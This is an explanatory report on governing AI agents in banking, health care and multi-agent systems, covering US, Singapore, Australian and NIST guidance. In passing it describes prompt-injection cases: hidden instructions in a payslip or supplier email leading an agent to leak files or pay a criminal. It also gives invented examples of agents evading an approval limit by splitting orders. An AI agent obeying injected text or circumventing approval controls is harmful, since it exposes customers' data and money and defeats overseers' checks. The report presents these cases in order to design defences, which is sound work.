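NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, announces further work on incident response, including clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users. NIST also plans to update SP 800-61, its main guidance on responding to cyber security incidents. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering one part on cyber security incidents that involve AI and possibly a second on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

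The second part could help organisations outside the October guide's main audience, such as an employer whose recruitment agent sends 200 mistaken rejection emails. But if the two parts recommended different responses, the employer would again have to decide whether the cause was an attack or a malfunction, perhaps before anyone knew why the agent had sent them.

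## Specialist agents in banking and health care

Banks and hospitals had rules for risky software long before anyone wrote guidance on agents. Those rules still apply when a bank or hospital adopts a specialist agent, along with the newer agent guidance and any duties attached to the underlying model.

Suppose a US bank uses an agent to process car loan applications. The agent runs on an outside developer's LLM. It collects an applicant's payslips and bank statements, passes the figures to a conventional credit model and emails the applicant the decision.

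General agent guidance, such as the joint advice from six cyber security agencies, covers the agent's permissions and its exposure to prompt injection. Banking and consumer law governs how the bank manages its risks and treats applicants. If the developer also offers its LLM in the EU, the AI Act requires it to document the model. A bank that assessed applicants in the EU would eventually have to follow the Act's high-risk rules too.

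Even if the bank restricted the agent's permissions exactly as the security agencies recommend, it could still give a rejected applicant the wrong reason.

### A narrow purpose can come with wide powers

The loan agent has one job, but it may need access to customer files, an email account and the loan database. If its login opens every customer's file, a hidden instruction in one applicant's payslip could cause the agent to leak the files of people who never asked for a loan. A writing assistant for the bank's staff has a much wider purpose, yet it can do less damage if it only drafts text.

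The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, or OCC (2026), which supervises US national banks, makes a similar comparison in a framework for its examiners published on 4 November. It notes that a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting.

An agent's powers can also grow while its stated purpose stays the same. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes financial firms that introduce an agent to support decisions, then gradually relax the confirmation steps and let it do more alone. The agent then has the authority of a high-risk system, but the firm still governs it as a cautious pilot. The loan agent might start by drafting letters, then get permission to send approvals because nobody complains about those, and later send rejections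 as well. Joshi and colleagues take this account from a single source and do not show how common the pattern is.

A bank can spot such growth more easily if it has written down what the agent may do. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the OCC suggests a testable purpose statement that covers the data an agent may use and the actions that need approval. Anything the agent does outside that purpose may count as a control failure, even if the result looks reasonable. If the loan agent waived a $15 late fee without authority, the customer would be pleased, but no control would have stopped the agent from waiving a much larger fee.

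### What the US model-risk guidance leaves out

Banks use statistical models for tasks such as estimating how likely a borrower is to default. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of such models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates.

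The three agencies advise banks to test a model before using it, compare its estimates with actual outcomes, and have independent experts challenge it. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Footnote 3 of the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". In the same footnote, the agencies tell banks to use their own risk management and governance to decide on controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that these tools are still subject to the general risk-management expectations for banks.

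The exclusion has a limited effect because SR 26-2 is not enforceable even for the models it covers. The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can act against legal violations or unsafe practices that result from poor model management. Even without the footnote, many agents would fall outside the definition of a model, because they send emails and change records instead of producing estimates.

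Banks lack a shared description of good practice for their newest systems. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, argue that the exclusion has left a gap in supervisory expectations. Hsu is a former Acting Comptroller of the Currency and knows how examiners work, but he and his colleagues are also proposing a tool to fill that gap.

Footnote 3 does not define "agentic", so it is unclear whether the term covers conventional systems that act on their own results. For example, a statistical fraud model might block a customer's card as soon as its score passes a limit. This system is an agent under the broad ISO definition but not under definitions that require a language model. A bank could therefore call it agentic and argue that the guidance on testing no longer applies, even though the statistical model has not changed.

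The OCC (2026) wrote in its bulletin on the new guidance that the agencies would soon ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including agents. The FDIC has separately asked for comments on how it examines banks' IT. In that request, it named agentic AI among the technologies behind new threats, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

The OCC's November framework fills part of this gap because it applies mainly to generative and agentic AI. It lists sixteen topics for examiners, including permitted use, vendor risk and internal audit. But Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) points out that the framework adds no new requirements and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Mayer Brown describes the OCC as the first federal bank regulator to publish an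 AI-specific framework, so banks whose main regulator is the Federal Reserve or the FDIC had no equivalent when it appeared.

Supervisors can still question banks without one. In October, all three agencies were asking banks how they limit and monitor agents, how they would shut one down and whether people remain involved in key decisions, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources.

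### A lending agent, step by step

The car-loan agent combines parts that SR 26-2 covers with parts that it leaves out:

| Step | What does the work | Does SR 26-2 cover it? | What else the bank has to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect payslips and bank statements | LLM with access to email and files | No | Data protection, prompt injection |
| Find the applicant's income and debts | LLM | No, but the figures feed a model that it covers | Accuracy of the figures |
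| Estimate the risk of default | Conventional credit model | Yes | Consumer credit law |
| Compare the estimate with the bank's limit | Fixed rule | Probably not, if the rule is simple | Whether the limit is appropriate |
| Write and send the decision | LLM | No | Correct reasons, no misleading statements |

Mistakes in the uncovered parts can affect the covered one. Suppose an applicant earns $4,200 a month and the agent reads the figure as $42,000. Even if the credit model works correctly, its estimate will be for someone with ten times the income. The Federal Reserve and its partners list input quality among the factors that determine a model's risk, so reviewers of the credit model have good reason to check the agent's figures too. If the bank tested the model on figures entered by staff, it does not yet know how well the model works with figures from an agent.

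The agent might also call the wrong model, for example by using the car-loan model to assess a small business. The agencies warn that even a sound and accurate model can carry high risk if someone misapplies it. Choosing the wrong tool is a typical agent error, and here it creates the kind of risk that SR 26-2 addresses.

US lenders have to send rejected applicants a letter, called an "adverse action notice", that gives the reasons. If the credit model rejected someone because of existing debts but the LLM wrote that their credit history was too short, the applicant might try to fix the wrong problem. The bank could avoid this by having conventional software copy the reasons from the credit model into a fixed template.

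Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC considers whether a bank can trace an output to a rationale adequate for such notices. The OCC also warns about invented statements on fees, rates, account status or policies, and says that AI does not change a bank's legal obligations. If the agent had sent wrong letters, the bank might have to identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each and have an independent party check that it had put things right.

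The OCC's examples place real-time credit decisions in Tier 1, the most critical of four illustrative tiers. AI-assisted underwriting and messages that an agent sends to customers are in Tier 2. The loan agent would probably be in Tier 1 if it issued decisions alone, and in Tier 2 if a loan officer made them. Having a human make the decision can therefore lower the tier, unlike in the European Commission's reading of the AI Act.

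Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the OCC prescribes neither a scoring formula nor a fixed list of controls for higher tiers, but that high-risk uses may warrant tighter limits on autonomy, closer human oversight and stricter tests. Two banks could therefore place the same loan agent in the same tier and supervise it quite differently.

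Testing the agent once may not be enough either. SR 26-2 already advises banks to examine models they buy, even if the vendor keeps the code secret, and to monitor them afterwards. Steptoe reports that the OCC sees a particular problem with systems whose behaviour changes after a model update or a new prompt. If the LLM's developer released a new version, the agent might read payslips differently even though nobody had changed the credit model.

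### Singapore's checks before each action

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, has concentrated on controls that operate while an agent is running. In July 2026 it worked with industry partners to publish Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a reference model that Hsu and colleagues summarise. In this model, software checks an agent's identity, the authority delegated to it, and the institution's controls and risk thresholds before an action goes ahead. The software also keeps a log designed to reveal tampering.

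In the car-loan agent, these checks would run after the LLM asked to send a letter and before the email system sent it. If the bank had authorised the agent to send only approvals, the software could block a rejection. An examiner using the OCC's framework would ask whether the bank had such a limit, and SAFR describes how the bank could enforce it.

Runtime checks are less useful against mistakes that stay within the agent's authority. The right agent could send a rejection letter that gives the wrong reason without exceeding its permissions or any risk threshold. To catch this, the bank would need a separate check that compares the letter with the credit model's result.

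### Agent Reliability Profiles

Hsu and colleagues want banks to describe their agents in a common format that outsiders can check. The non-profit organisation MLCommons supports their proposal, a working draft dated September 2026. Each description, called an Agent Reliability Profile, would record a limited claim about one agent as a particular institution has set it up, including its model version, tools and permissions. Two banks using the same product could therefore need different Profiles.

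They write the scope of the claim for a deployment *D* as

*S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)*

Here *T* is the agent's autonomy tier, *O* is the field and conditions in which it operates, *A⁺* and *A⁻* are the actions it may and may not take, and *C* is the set of controls around it. A Profile for the car-loan agent might contain the following:

| Part of the scope | Possible entry for the car-loan agent |
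|---|---|
| Autonomy (*T*) | T2: a loan officer approves every material action |
| Operating domain (*O*) | Car loans to consumers in one US state |
| Permitted actions (*A⁺*) | Read documents, run the credit model, draft letters, send approved letters |
| Prohibited actions (*A⁻*) | Pay out loans, change permissions, create other agents |
| Controls (*C*) | Access to one application at a time, approval before sending, full logs |

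The autonomy tiers range from T0, for an agent that can only read or suggest, to T4, for one that acts without approval while software blocks anything outside its limits. Hsu and colleagues base the tier on what people do as well as on the agent's settings. If a loan officer approved 200 letters in ten minutes without changing one, they would treat the agent as T3, where it does the whole task and asks for help only when necessary. They suggest testing reviewers by occasionally inserting a harmless but incorrect proposal, which the system stops before it takes effect.

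The complete Profile adds evidence, minimum safety conditions, an expiry rule, and the identities of the issuer and the agent. Failing a minimum condition blocks the Profile, even if the agent's average results are good. The Profiles in the draft's two worked examples expire after a month, or sooner if the model, tools or controls change materially.

There are three levels of assurance. At Level 1, the institution compiles the Profile from its own documents and settings without running the agent. At Level 2, the institution tests the agent, and at Level 3, an independent assessor runs the tests. Each of the four parts of the scope gets its own level, and the overall level is the lowest of them. If the bank had independent tests for the agent's actions, domain and controls but only its own documents on autonomy, the overall level would be 1.

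Hsu and colleagues report no trial of the Profiles. They plan to agree on terms first and then have institutions produce Level 1 Profiles for real agents, and they may stop if these cost too much or do not help anyone make decisions. They also list as an open question whether different reviewers would classify the same agent the same way. Until this is known, banks and supervisors cannot be sure that two agents with the same entries are comparable.

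The number of agents could also be a problem. Hsu and colleagues cite a report from the bank BNY that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on a shared platform. Hsu and colleagues propose a Profile for the platform, whose limits the individual agents would inherit, so that each agent wouldn't have to be assessed from scratch. But they acknowledge that one faulty claim about the platform would undermine every Profile that relied on it.

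Even a Level 3 Profile would not show that the car-loan agent treats applicants fairly. The proposal covers whether an agent stays within its limits and works reliably. It leaves fairness, explanations, consumer law and the adequacy of cyber security to other rules. An agent could follow its instructions while the credit model it calls discriminates against some applicants.

### Scheduling appointments and recommending treatment

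In a hospital, the agent with more powers can have the less dangerous job. Compare an agent that books appointments with one that reads patients' records and recommends treatment to a doctor:

| | Appointment agent | Treatment agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it can do | Book, move and cancel appointments; write to patients | Read records and make recommendations |
| A serious mistake | Cancels an urgent follow-up | Overlooks an allergy |
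| Can staff undo it? | Usually, if they notice in time | Not always, once the patient has taken the drug |
| A useful limit | Only staff can cancel urgent appointments | Only a doctor can order treatment |

The appointment agent can change the hospital's systems, while the treatment agent needs a doctor to act on its recommendations. But a doctor who trusts the recommendations may approve them as quickly as the loan officer approved the letters. In its summary of the OCC framework, Steptoe asks whether the people who oversee an agent have the information, authority and practical ability to intervene. A hospital could ask the same about a doctor who has two minutes to review each recommendation.

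An appointment agent can also end up making medical decisions. Finding a free slot is clerical work, but if the hospital has too few slots and lets the agent decide which patients can wait, the agent is judging medical urgency, even though the hospital still calls it a scheduling tool.

In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA applies to both agents when they handle protected health information. Even an appointment with a cancer specialist reveals something about a patient's health. Prakash and colleagues note that HIPAA has no controls specifically for agents. They add that its requirements on access, audits, data integrity and secure transmission still create expectations for any system that handles such information.

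These requirements protect the data, but rules on medical devices are more relevant to whether a recommendation is medically sound. Under the EU AI Act, the treatment agent could be high-risk as part of a medical device that needs an outside assessment, while an agent that only books appointments would probably not be.

### What existing frameworks lack for hospitals

Prakash and colleagues examined fourteen laws, frameworks, technical standards and studies to see how well they would help a health care organisation manage many agents. They found plenty of principles but little practical guidance on how to register, authorise, monitor, update and retire an agent. For example, if a hospital department stops using its appointment agent, someone still has to cancel the agent's login, but Prakash and colleagues found no standard set of records that would prove this had happened.

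They found related gaps in other documents:

- The EU AI Act sets expectations for organisations but isn't tailored to groups of agents whose behaviour changes quickly.
- NIST's general AI risk framework and its supplement on generative AI cover the whole life of a system, but each organisation still has to design its own agent register, permission checks and procedure for removing access.
- Technical standards for finding and identifying agents help a hospital see which agents it has, but do not enforce its policies.

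Prakash and colleagues also found few measures of "agent sprawl", which occurs when departments introduce overlapping agents without clear owners. Their search was quick and selective rather than systematic, so they may have missed relevant guidance. Their review also predates the OCC's framework, which suggests that banks link each use of AI to an owner, a provider and its permissions. A hospital could use a similar inventory.

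To fill these gaps, Prakash and colleagues designed a framework that includes a register of agents, limits on the use of patient data, rules enforced while agents run, and automatic removal of access when an agent is retired. In computer simulations of three invented health care organisations, they compared it with no governance, a register alone and a simplified version of NIST's framework. Over six simulated months, their framework reduced incidents by 56–63% compared with no governance.

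Those figures come from assumptions about how often incidents happen and how well each approach detects them, not from hospital data. The simplified NIST version also did not explicitly include some of the features Prakash and colleagues consider most valuable, such as automatic removal of access, which gave their own framework an advantage. The simulation is more informative about how much the framework depends on being fully introduced. When a simulated organisation stopped halfway, about 80% of the benefit disappeared.

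### Sector rules or common rules

Sector rules can address harms that general agent guidance would easily miss. The OCC recognizes that a wrong interest rate in a chat message may unlawfully mislead customers, and that rejected applicants need to be told the true reason for the decision. In health care, the register that Prakash and colleagues propose records each agent's "clinical scope of practice", a concept hospitals already use to limit what their staff may do.

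Sectors such as banking also have supervisors who can demand records and act on unsafe practices, an advantage that lasts only as long as the supervisors keep those powers. FedScoop reports that US Senator Elizabeth Warren has urged the three banking agencies to rescind policy changes that limit examiners' enforcement powers.

Sector rules can also leave gaps. Three agencies adopted the same exclusion in SR 26-2, but only the OCC then published a framework for examining what the exclusion left out. Other gaps can appear between sectors. If a hospital's agent offered patients instalment plans for their bills, it would handle medical records and credit in the same conversation. A health regulator might not check for misleading interest rates, and the hospital might have no banking supervisor.

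Common rules would help with such cases and with vendors that sell similar agents to banks and hospitals. Both need to know what an agent can access, who approved it and how to stop it. But common rules are often too general to determine whether a particular agent is safe. Hsu and colleagues criticise NIST's AI risk framework for providing no metric or threshold, so an organisation can follow it without learning how reliable its agents are.

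The two approaches can be combined. Hsu and colleagues believe their Profiles could work outside finance if experts in each field rewrote the details, especially those on the operating domain. Joshi and colleagues built a prototype that checks an agent's actions against rules outside the LLM, using definitions that each sector can supply. If a hospital bans agents from reading protected health information, the software also blocks a child's cancer record, because the medical definitions list it as a type of health record. A bank could use the same software with financial definitions. The prototype shows that the design is possible, but it isn't evidence that the system is ready for a hospital, because it only simulates checking credentials.

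This suggests using common rules to describe an agent's powers and enforce limits on them, and sector rules to determine which mistakes matter most. Sending an email to the wrong person is the same technical failure in a bank and a hospital, but the harm depends on whether the email contains a loan offer or a diagnosis. Lawmakers would still have to decide which supervisor was responsible for the hospital's instalment-plan agent.

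## Several agents run by one organisation

An organisation that runs all its own agents can choose their models, tasks and permissions, and can test them together before they affect anyone outside. The agents may still fail as a group even if each works well alone. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) examine this problem for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. They note that departments tend to automate their work separately, although the work overlaps. When a company hires someone, for instance, an HR agent has to coordinate with an IT agent that creates the new employee's accounts and a finance agent that sets up the salary.

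### One wrong stock figure in three arrangements

IMDA describes three simple ways to arrange a group of agents: a sequence, a supervisor with specialists, and a swarm. In a sequence, each agent's output becomes the next agent's input, while in a swarm the agents work at the same time and hand tasks to one another.

IMDA also gives the example of an invented inventory figure that leads a company to order too much or too little. The effect depends on how the agents are arranged. For example, a retailer might have 1,200 kettles in its warehouse and top up to 1,500 every month, so it needs to order 300, but its stock agent wrongly reports only 120 in stock.

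When the agents work in sequence, the purchasing agent receives this figure and orders 1,380 kettles. A warehouse agent then rents more space, and a transport agent books lorries. The transport agent receives only the order, which looks like any other, and never the stock figure. But because the mistake can take only one route, staff can trace it back step by step, and a single check after the stock agent could have stopped it.

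A supervisor agent would receive the figure first. It could compare 120 with last week's count of 1,250 and ask for a recount. If it does not, it may pass the figure to several specialists at once. The pricing agent may then raise the product's price because it seems scarce, and the purchasing agent may order more of it. The specialists are unlikely to correct the mistake because, as Reid and colleagues note, they generally cannot see the whole task.

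In a swarm, the stock agent might share the figure with every other agent. A delivery agent may have a record of 1,000 kettles arriving on Monday and could object, but perhaps only after the purchasing agent has placed the order. Other agents may also repeat the figure, making it seem to come from several sources. Staff would then have to trace how it passed from agent to agent.

IMDA doesn't consider any of the three arrangements best for every task. It suggests a sequence for work with fixed steps and a swarm for open-ended work such as brainstorming. Reordering kettles follows the same steps every month, so a sequence with a check on the stock figure would probably be safest.

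Reid and colleagues add a fourth arrangement, in which departments introduce agents separately. Each agent has its own ongoing task, and the agents find one another when they need to. Such a group may have no overall designer, so nobody may have decided where the checks should go.

### Why safe agents can form an unsafe system

Testing the purchasing agent alone would not have revealed the problem with the kettles, because the agent ordered the right number for the stock figure it was given, 120. A human buyer might have asked how stock could fall by 90% in a week, but Reid and colleagues write that an LLM agent typically accepts such input uncritically.

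Agents can also cause harm together even if none of them breaks a rule. In one of Reid and colleagues' invented cases, a retailer has one agent that keeps products in stock and another that limits the money tied up in unsold goods. The first increases its orders, the second delays them, and the first responds by marking every order as critical. The second agent then requires the chief financial officer's approval for any order above $10,000, so the first splits large orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents meet their targets, but the company loses its bulk discounts and still runs out of some products.

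Separate permissions may not protect data either. An HR agent may need salary records, and a scheduling agent may need to message all staff. If the HR agent includes someone's salary in a message to the scheduling agent, and the scheduling agent copies it into an announcement, the salary leaks even though both agents used only the access the company gave them. Reid and colleagues point out that such leaks can happen without any error in access control.

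The risk also grows with the number of handovers between agents. If each handover succeeds 99% of the time, ten handovers all succeed about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904), and fifty all succeed about 60% of the time. These figures assume that handovers fail independently, that a single failure spoils the result and that nobody corrects it along the way. If one cause, such as a network fault, made all the handovers in a run fail together, ten handovers could all succeed up to 99% of the time.

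A larger group also has more connections that can go wrong. If every agent can contact every other, as in some swarms, a group of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 connections, so five agents have 10 and twenty have 190. Twenty agents in a sequence have only 19, as does a supervisor with 19 specialists.

The number of possible outcomes grows even faster. If each agent can do one of three things, five agents have 243 possible combinations of actions and twenty have about 3.5 billion. No organisation could test them all, and IMDA warns that tests of individual agents cannot predict some of the behaviour that emerges when they work together.

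### The Gradient Institute's six failure modes

Reid and colleagues identify six ways in which a group of agents can fail, and illustrate each with an invented case:

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | Other agents build on one agent's mistake | A forecasting agent reads 10.5K on a chart as 105K; other agents buy materials, reschedule the factory and book lorries for 105,000 units |
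| Communication failures | Agents lose information or interpret it differently | An engineering agent calls a damaged substation "stable"; a public relations agent announces that power is back, and the surge in demand causes a second blackout |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents on the same or similar models share a weakness | Five fraud-detection agents all miss the same new scheme |
| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce one another's errors | One agent insists on a social media campaign, and the others drop trade shows and business partnerships |
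| Deficient theory of mind | Agents make wrong assumptions about what other agents know or will do | One agent orders large numbers of games consoles while another raises the price by 250%, so few sell |
| Mixed motive dynamics | Agents pursue goals that conflict | The two retail agents fight over stock and cash |

The table shows how agents could fail but not how often they do. When the report came out in July 2025, Reid and colleagues had little data on real failures, and they expected companies to keep such failures quiet to protect their reputations. IMDA's list of multi-agent risks draws on their report, so it is not independent confirmation. IMDA adds that researchers are still studying how far groups of agents introduce new kinds of risk.

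The substation case is difficult to prevent because neither agent makes a factual error at first. The engineering agent uses "stable" to mean that the substation is no longer about to fail, although it can't yet carry a full load. The public relations agent takes the word to mean that the problem is over. A fixed set of status codes, such as "no load", "partial load" and "full load", would make misunderstanding less likely. Reid and colleagues also recommend telling agents when to ask for clarification, and cite research in which explicitly instructing them to ask helped.

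The categories overlap. The loss on the consoles could count as a communication failure, because neither agent told the other its plan, or as a conflict between goals, because each agent pursued its own. A company could prevent the loss without settling which it was, by requiring the two agents to agree on a price before either acted.

Better models would help with some of these failures more than others. A model that reads charts accurately would not start the cascade in the first row. But Reid and colleagues expect conflicts between goals to worsen as agents get better at pursuing their own objectives. A more capable stock agent might find a way around the approval limit sooner. The company would have to change the agents' targets instead, for example by measuring both on total profit.

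### Agents that share a model

Many organisations run all their agents on the same LLM because it is simpler to maintain. If the LLM has a blind spot, every agent may have it. In the fraud case, the five agents have different jobs, from monitoring transactions to checking compliance, but all are variants of one model. Criminals find a pattern of wording that the model consistently misclassifies. The agents all judge the transactions legitimate, and the system reports high confidence because they agree.

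Several agents on one model can still correct some errors by voting, because random sampling may lead an LLM to answer the same question differently each time. If five agents each had an independent 10% chance of answering wrongly, a majority would be wrong in only about 0.9% of cases. But if all five were wrong in the same 10% of cases, the vote would be wrong in 10% of cases too. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that voting can reduce individual errors, but how much it helps depends on whether those errors come from random variation or are shared by all the agents.

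Using models from different developers should reduce the problem but not remove it. Reid and colleagues explain that these models often have similar designs, overlapping training data and similar training methods. An organisation therefore cannot assume that two models fail independently just because they come from different companies.

Shared weaknesses need a different remedy from conformity bias, which arises when agents influence one another. Having each agent answer before it receives the others' answers would reduce conformity, but the fraud agents would miss the scheme even if they never communicated.

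An organisation that uses a single model for all its agents has only one model to examine, but Reid and colleagues warn that if a whole government or multinational company standardised on one, any flaw in it could affect the entire network. Updates add to this risk, because a new version of a shared model would change all the agents at once. Reid and colleagues advise testing an agent again after every software update.

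### Finding failures before deployment

Reid and colleagues recommend testing a group of agents in four stages: simple simulations, realistic tests in isolation, a small pilot with extra supervision, and full use with monitoring. If results from one stage contradict those from an earlier one, the organisation should find out why before continuing.

Before deployment, they rely mainly on simulation. The surroundings are artificial, but the agents have the same models, instructions and tools that the organisation plans to use. A simulation can run for many rounds, which matters because an agent's behaviour depends on the messages it has already received. The retailer could give its agents the stock figure of 120 and record how many surplus kettles they order. It could also measure how long a manager takes to trace the order back to the wrong figure.

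Testers can look for particular failures too:

- **Shared weaknesses:** Give each agent the same unfamiliar cases separately and see whether they all make the same mistakes.
- **Conformity:** Show an agent false answers that seem to come from other agents, and count how often it abandons a correct answer.
- **Wrong assumptions about other agents:** Have each agent predict what the others will do next and compare the predictions with what happens.
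- **Misunderstandings:** Search the agents' messages for ambiguous words such as "stable", or cut off a communication channel to see how they cope.
- **Conflicting goals:** Simulate several months of purchases and compare each agent's results with the company's total profit.

Reid and colleagues also recommend red teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail, for instance by adding a faulty agent. This is useful because rare failures can easily go unseen in ordinary runs. A failure that occurs in one run out of a thousand has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a hundred independent runs.

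A simulation can also be too simple to predict how often agents will fail in practice. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor. If agents failed in 2% of simulated runs and the organisation chose a factor of 3, it would plan for failures in 6% of real runs. They advise larger factors for more complex settings but give no numbers, so the estimate depends heavily on the organisation's judgement.

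Pilots may not show how much harm coordination problems would cause later, because staff who supervise closely may correct them. Testers can use another LLM to search long conversation logs, but Reid and colleagues recommend checking its judgements against those of people. If it is the same model the agents use, it may also miss the same problems they do.

Reid and colleagues describe these methods but do not apply the full set to a real company's agents, so it is uncertain how well the tests predict failures. One of their simplest suggestions is to compare the group with a single agent on the same work, since the group may perform no better.

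### One powerful agent or several narrow ones

IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026) advises using several agents with narrow roles, such as one for scheduling and another for coding projects, instead of a single "all-powerful" agent. By default, an OpenClaw agent has the same access as the user account that installed it, so an attacker who takes over the agent can use every password and access key it holds. By late April 2026, one database had recorded more than 400 vulnerabilities related to OpenClaw, over ten of them critical.

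If each agent has only the access it needs, an attacker who takes over the scheduling agent cannot change the code. But several agents can fail in ways that one agent can't. In the case study, IMDA warns of complex behaviour when agents interact.

The Australian Government addendum on agentic AI contains a similar tension. Agencies must narrow each agent's scope to reduce errors, but they should also weigh the trade-offs of using several agents. The main drawbacks it mentions are slower responses and the extra logic needed to connect the agents. That passage does not mention shared blind spots or conflicting goals.

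IMDA's example involves little conflict between the two aims. A scheduling agent and a coding agent can do their jobs without exchanging messages, so separating them reduces what an attacker could reach without adding handovers.

The choice is harder when the agents have to work together. Suppose the retailer has one agent that reads suppliers' emails, updates the stock records and pays invoices. A hidden instruction in an email could make the agent pay a criminal. The retailer could split the work between a reading agent, which has no access to the bank account, and a payment agent, which never opens an email.

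This would protect the money only if the payment agent did not pay whatever the reading agent requested. Otherwise, the hidden instruction could still trigger a payment through a message from the reading agent. The retailer could allow the reading agent to pass on only an invoice number and an amount, and have conventional software check both against an approved order. The two agents would also need separate user accounts, because two OpenClaw agents on the same account could have the same access regardless of their instructions.

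Splitting one agent into several is therefore most worthwhile when its tasks need different permissions, at least one of those permissions could cause serious harm, and the agents need to exchange only a few facts that ordinary software can check. It is especially useful when one task involves untrusted text and another involves money or important records.

The case for dividing work among agents is much weaker if every agent needs the same data or the agents have to exchange long explanations. Three agents that write a report from public web pages might work faster than one, but dividing the work would do little for security because none of them has dangerous access. It could also introduce errors if one agent left out a detail that another needed.

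An organisation may do better than either arrangement by removing permissions from the single agent or replacing part of it with a fixed procedure. IMDA considers fixed procedures more suitable for some tasks. The retailer, for example, might not need a payment agent, since conventional software can pay an invoice that matches an approved order.

These measures might not catch the mistake about the kettles. An order for 1,380 could come from an authorised agent and go to an approved supplier, so the retailer would still need to check the stock figure.

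### NIST's plan for single-agent and multi-agent systems

NIST plans separate guidance for organisations that use one agent and those that use several. The guidance will consist of control overlays. Each overlay selects security controls from SP 800-53, an existing catalogue that covers ordinary software, and adapts them to one kind of system. For example, an overlay could take a general requirement to keep logs and specify that the logs must show which agent instructed another.

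NIST (2025) released a concept paper for the project on 14 August 2025. The project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists five proposed uses: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems and AI development. According to the digital health site DHInsights, the single-agent category includes workplace and coding assistants that can act on their own, while the multi-agent category covers agents that coordinate to complete complex workflows.

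So far, the two categories differ only in the systems they describe, because NIST has not published the controls for either. On 20 October 2026, the project page offered only the concept paper and a January outline of the overlay for predictive AI. In that outline, NIST (2026) planned five reports, the last of which, NISTIR 8605D, would cover both single-agent and multi-agent systems. The separate overlays may therefore become two parts of the same report.

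The series also appears to be late. NIST planned to issue drafts of the first two reports by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June), but neither was on the project page in October.

The overlays will probably cover some multi-agent failures better than others. NIST wants them to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025), a set of NIST slides, predicts that the controls will largely resemble those for any software. Such controls could prevent a scheduling agent from receiving salary data. They are less likely to help with the conflict between the two agents over stock and cash, because neither agent exceeds its access.

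NIST originally called the project "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems". On 20 October 2026, it replaced "AI" with "SI" in the name to comply with the executive order on terminology. The project still covers the same five uses, and older documents keep their original wording.

Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the order's definition of super intelligence, which covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. That could still change. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition and assess whether it should replace the current one.

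## Agents of different organisations that interact

Most guidance on agents addresses one organisation at a time, and much of the advice works only if that organisation can configure, test and stop every agent involved. After the mistaken order for kettles, the retailer could correct its stock agent and test all its agents together, but it could not correct a supplier's agent or include it in those tests.

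Some of the advice still helps when an agent deals with another organisation's agent. For example, the retailer can limit what its purchasing agent may spend. But it cannot tell what instructions the supplier's agent has, or whether an attacker has taken over that agent. If something goes wrong, each company holds only its own part of the records, and neither can recall data or reverse a deal without the other's help.

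A company may also deal with outside agents without planning to. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) warns that a service built for human customers becomes part of a multi-agent system as soon as a customer sends an agent to use it. A separate interface for agents would not solve this, because an agent can still use the page meant for people.

### The Australian AI Safety Institute's three tiers

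Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned the report from the Gradient Institute. It came out on 10 August 2026 as the Australian AI Safety Institute's first publication. Reid and colleagues had examined agents inside one organisation a year earlier. Here they sort multi-agent systems into three tiers, according to the rules that all the interacting agents share:

- **Singular governance:** One organisation governs every agent.
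- **Federated governance:** Several organisations accept the same rules. They may agree on these among themselves, or a party such as an online marketplace may set them.
- **Open environments:** Nobody is in charge, and common rules exist only where participants adopt them voluntarily.

The tier depends on whom an agent deals with, not on how capable it is. The report uses the tiers to work out who can act against each risk:

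| Tier | What the organisation can do alone | What other parties can do | What nobody can yet provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | Set every agent's permissions, log and test the whole system, shut it down | Little needed | Tests that reliably predict how the group will behave in use |
| Federated | Limit and monitor its own agent, require approval for large deals, test it against imitation partners | Members can agree on definitions, joint tests and a dispute procedure; the operator of the shared systems can enforce message formats, keep common records and pause trading | A dependable way to make different vendors' identity systems work together |
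| Open | Treat outside agents as untrusted, cap its own agent's actions and spending, refuse risky deals | Volunteers can adopt the same identity standards, sign their software tools and share reports of incidents | An identity issuer that everyone trusts, a way to halt a failure across platforms, monitoring of the whole agent population |

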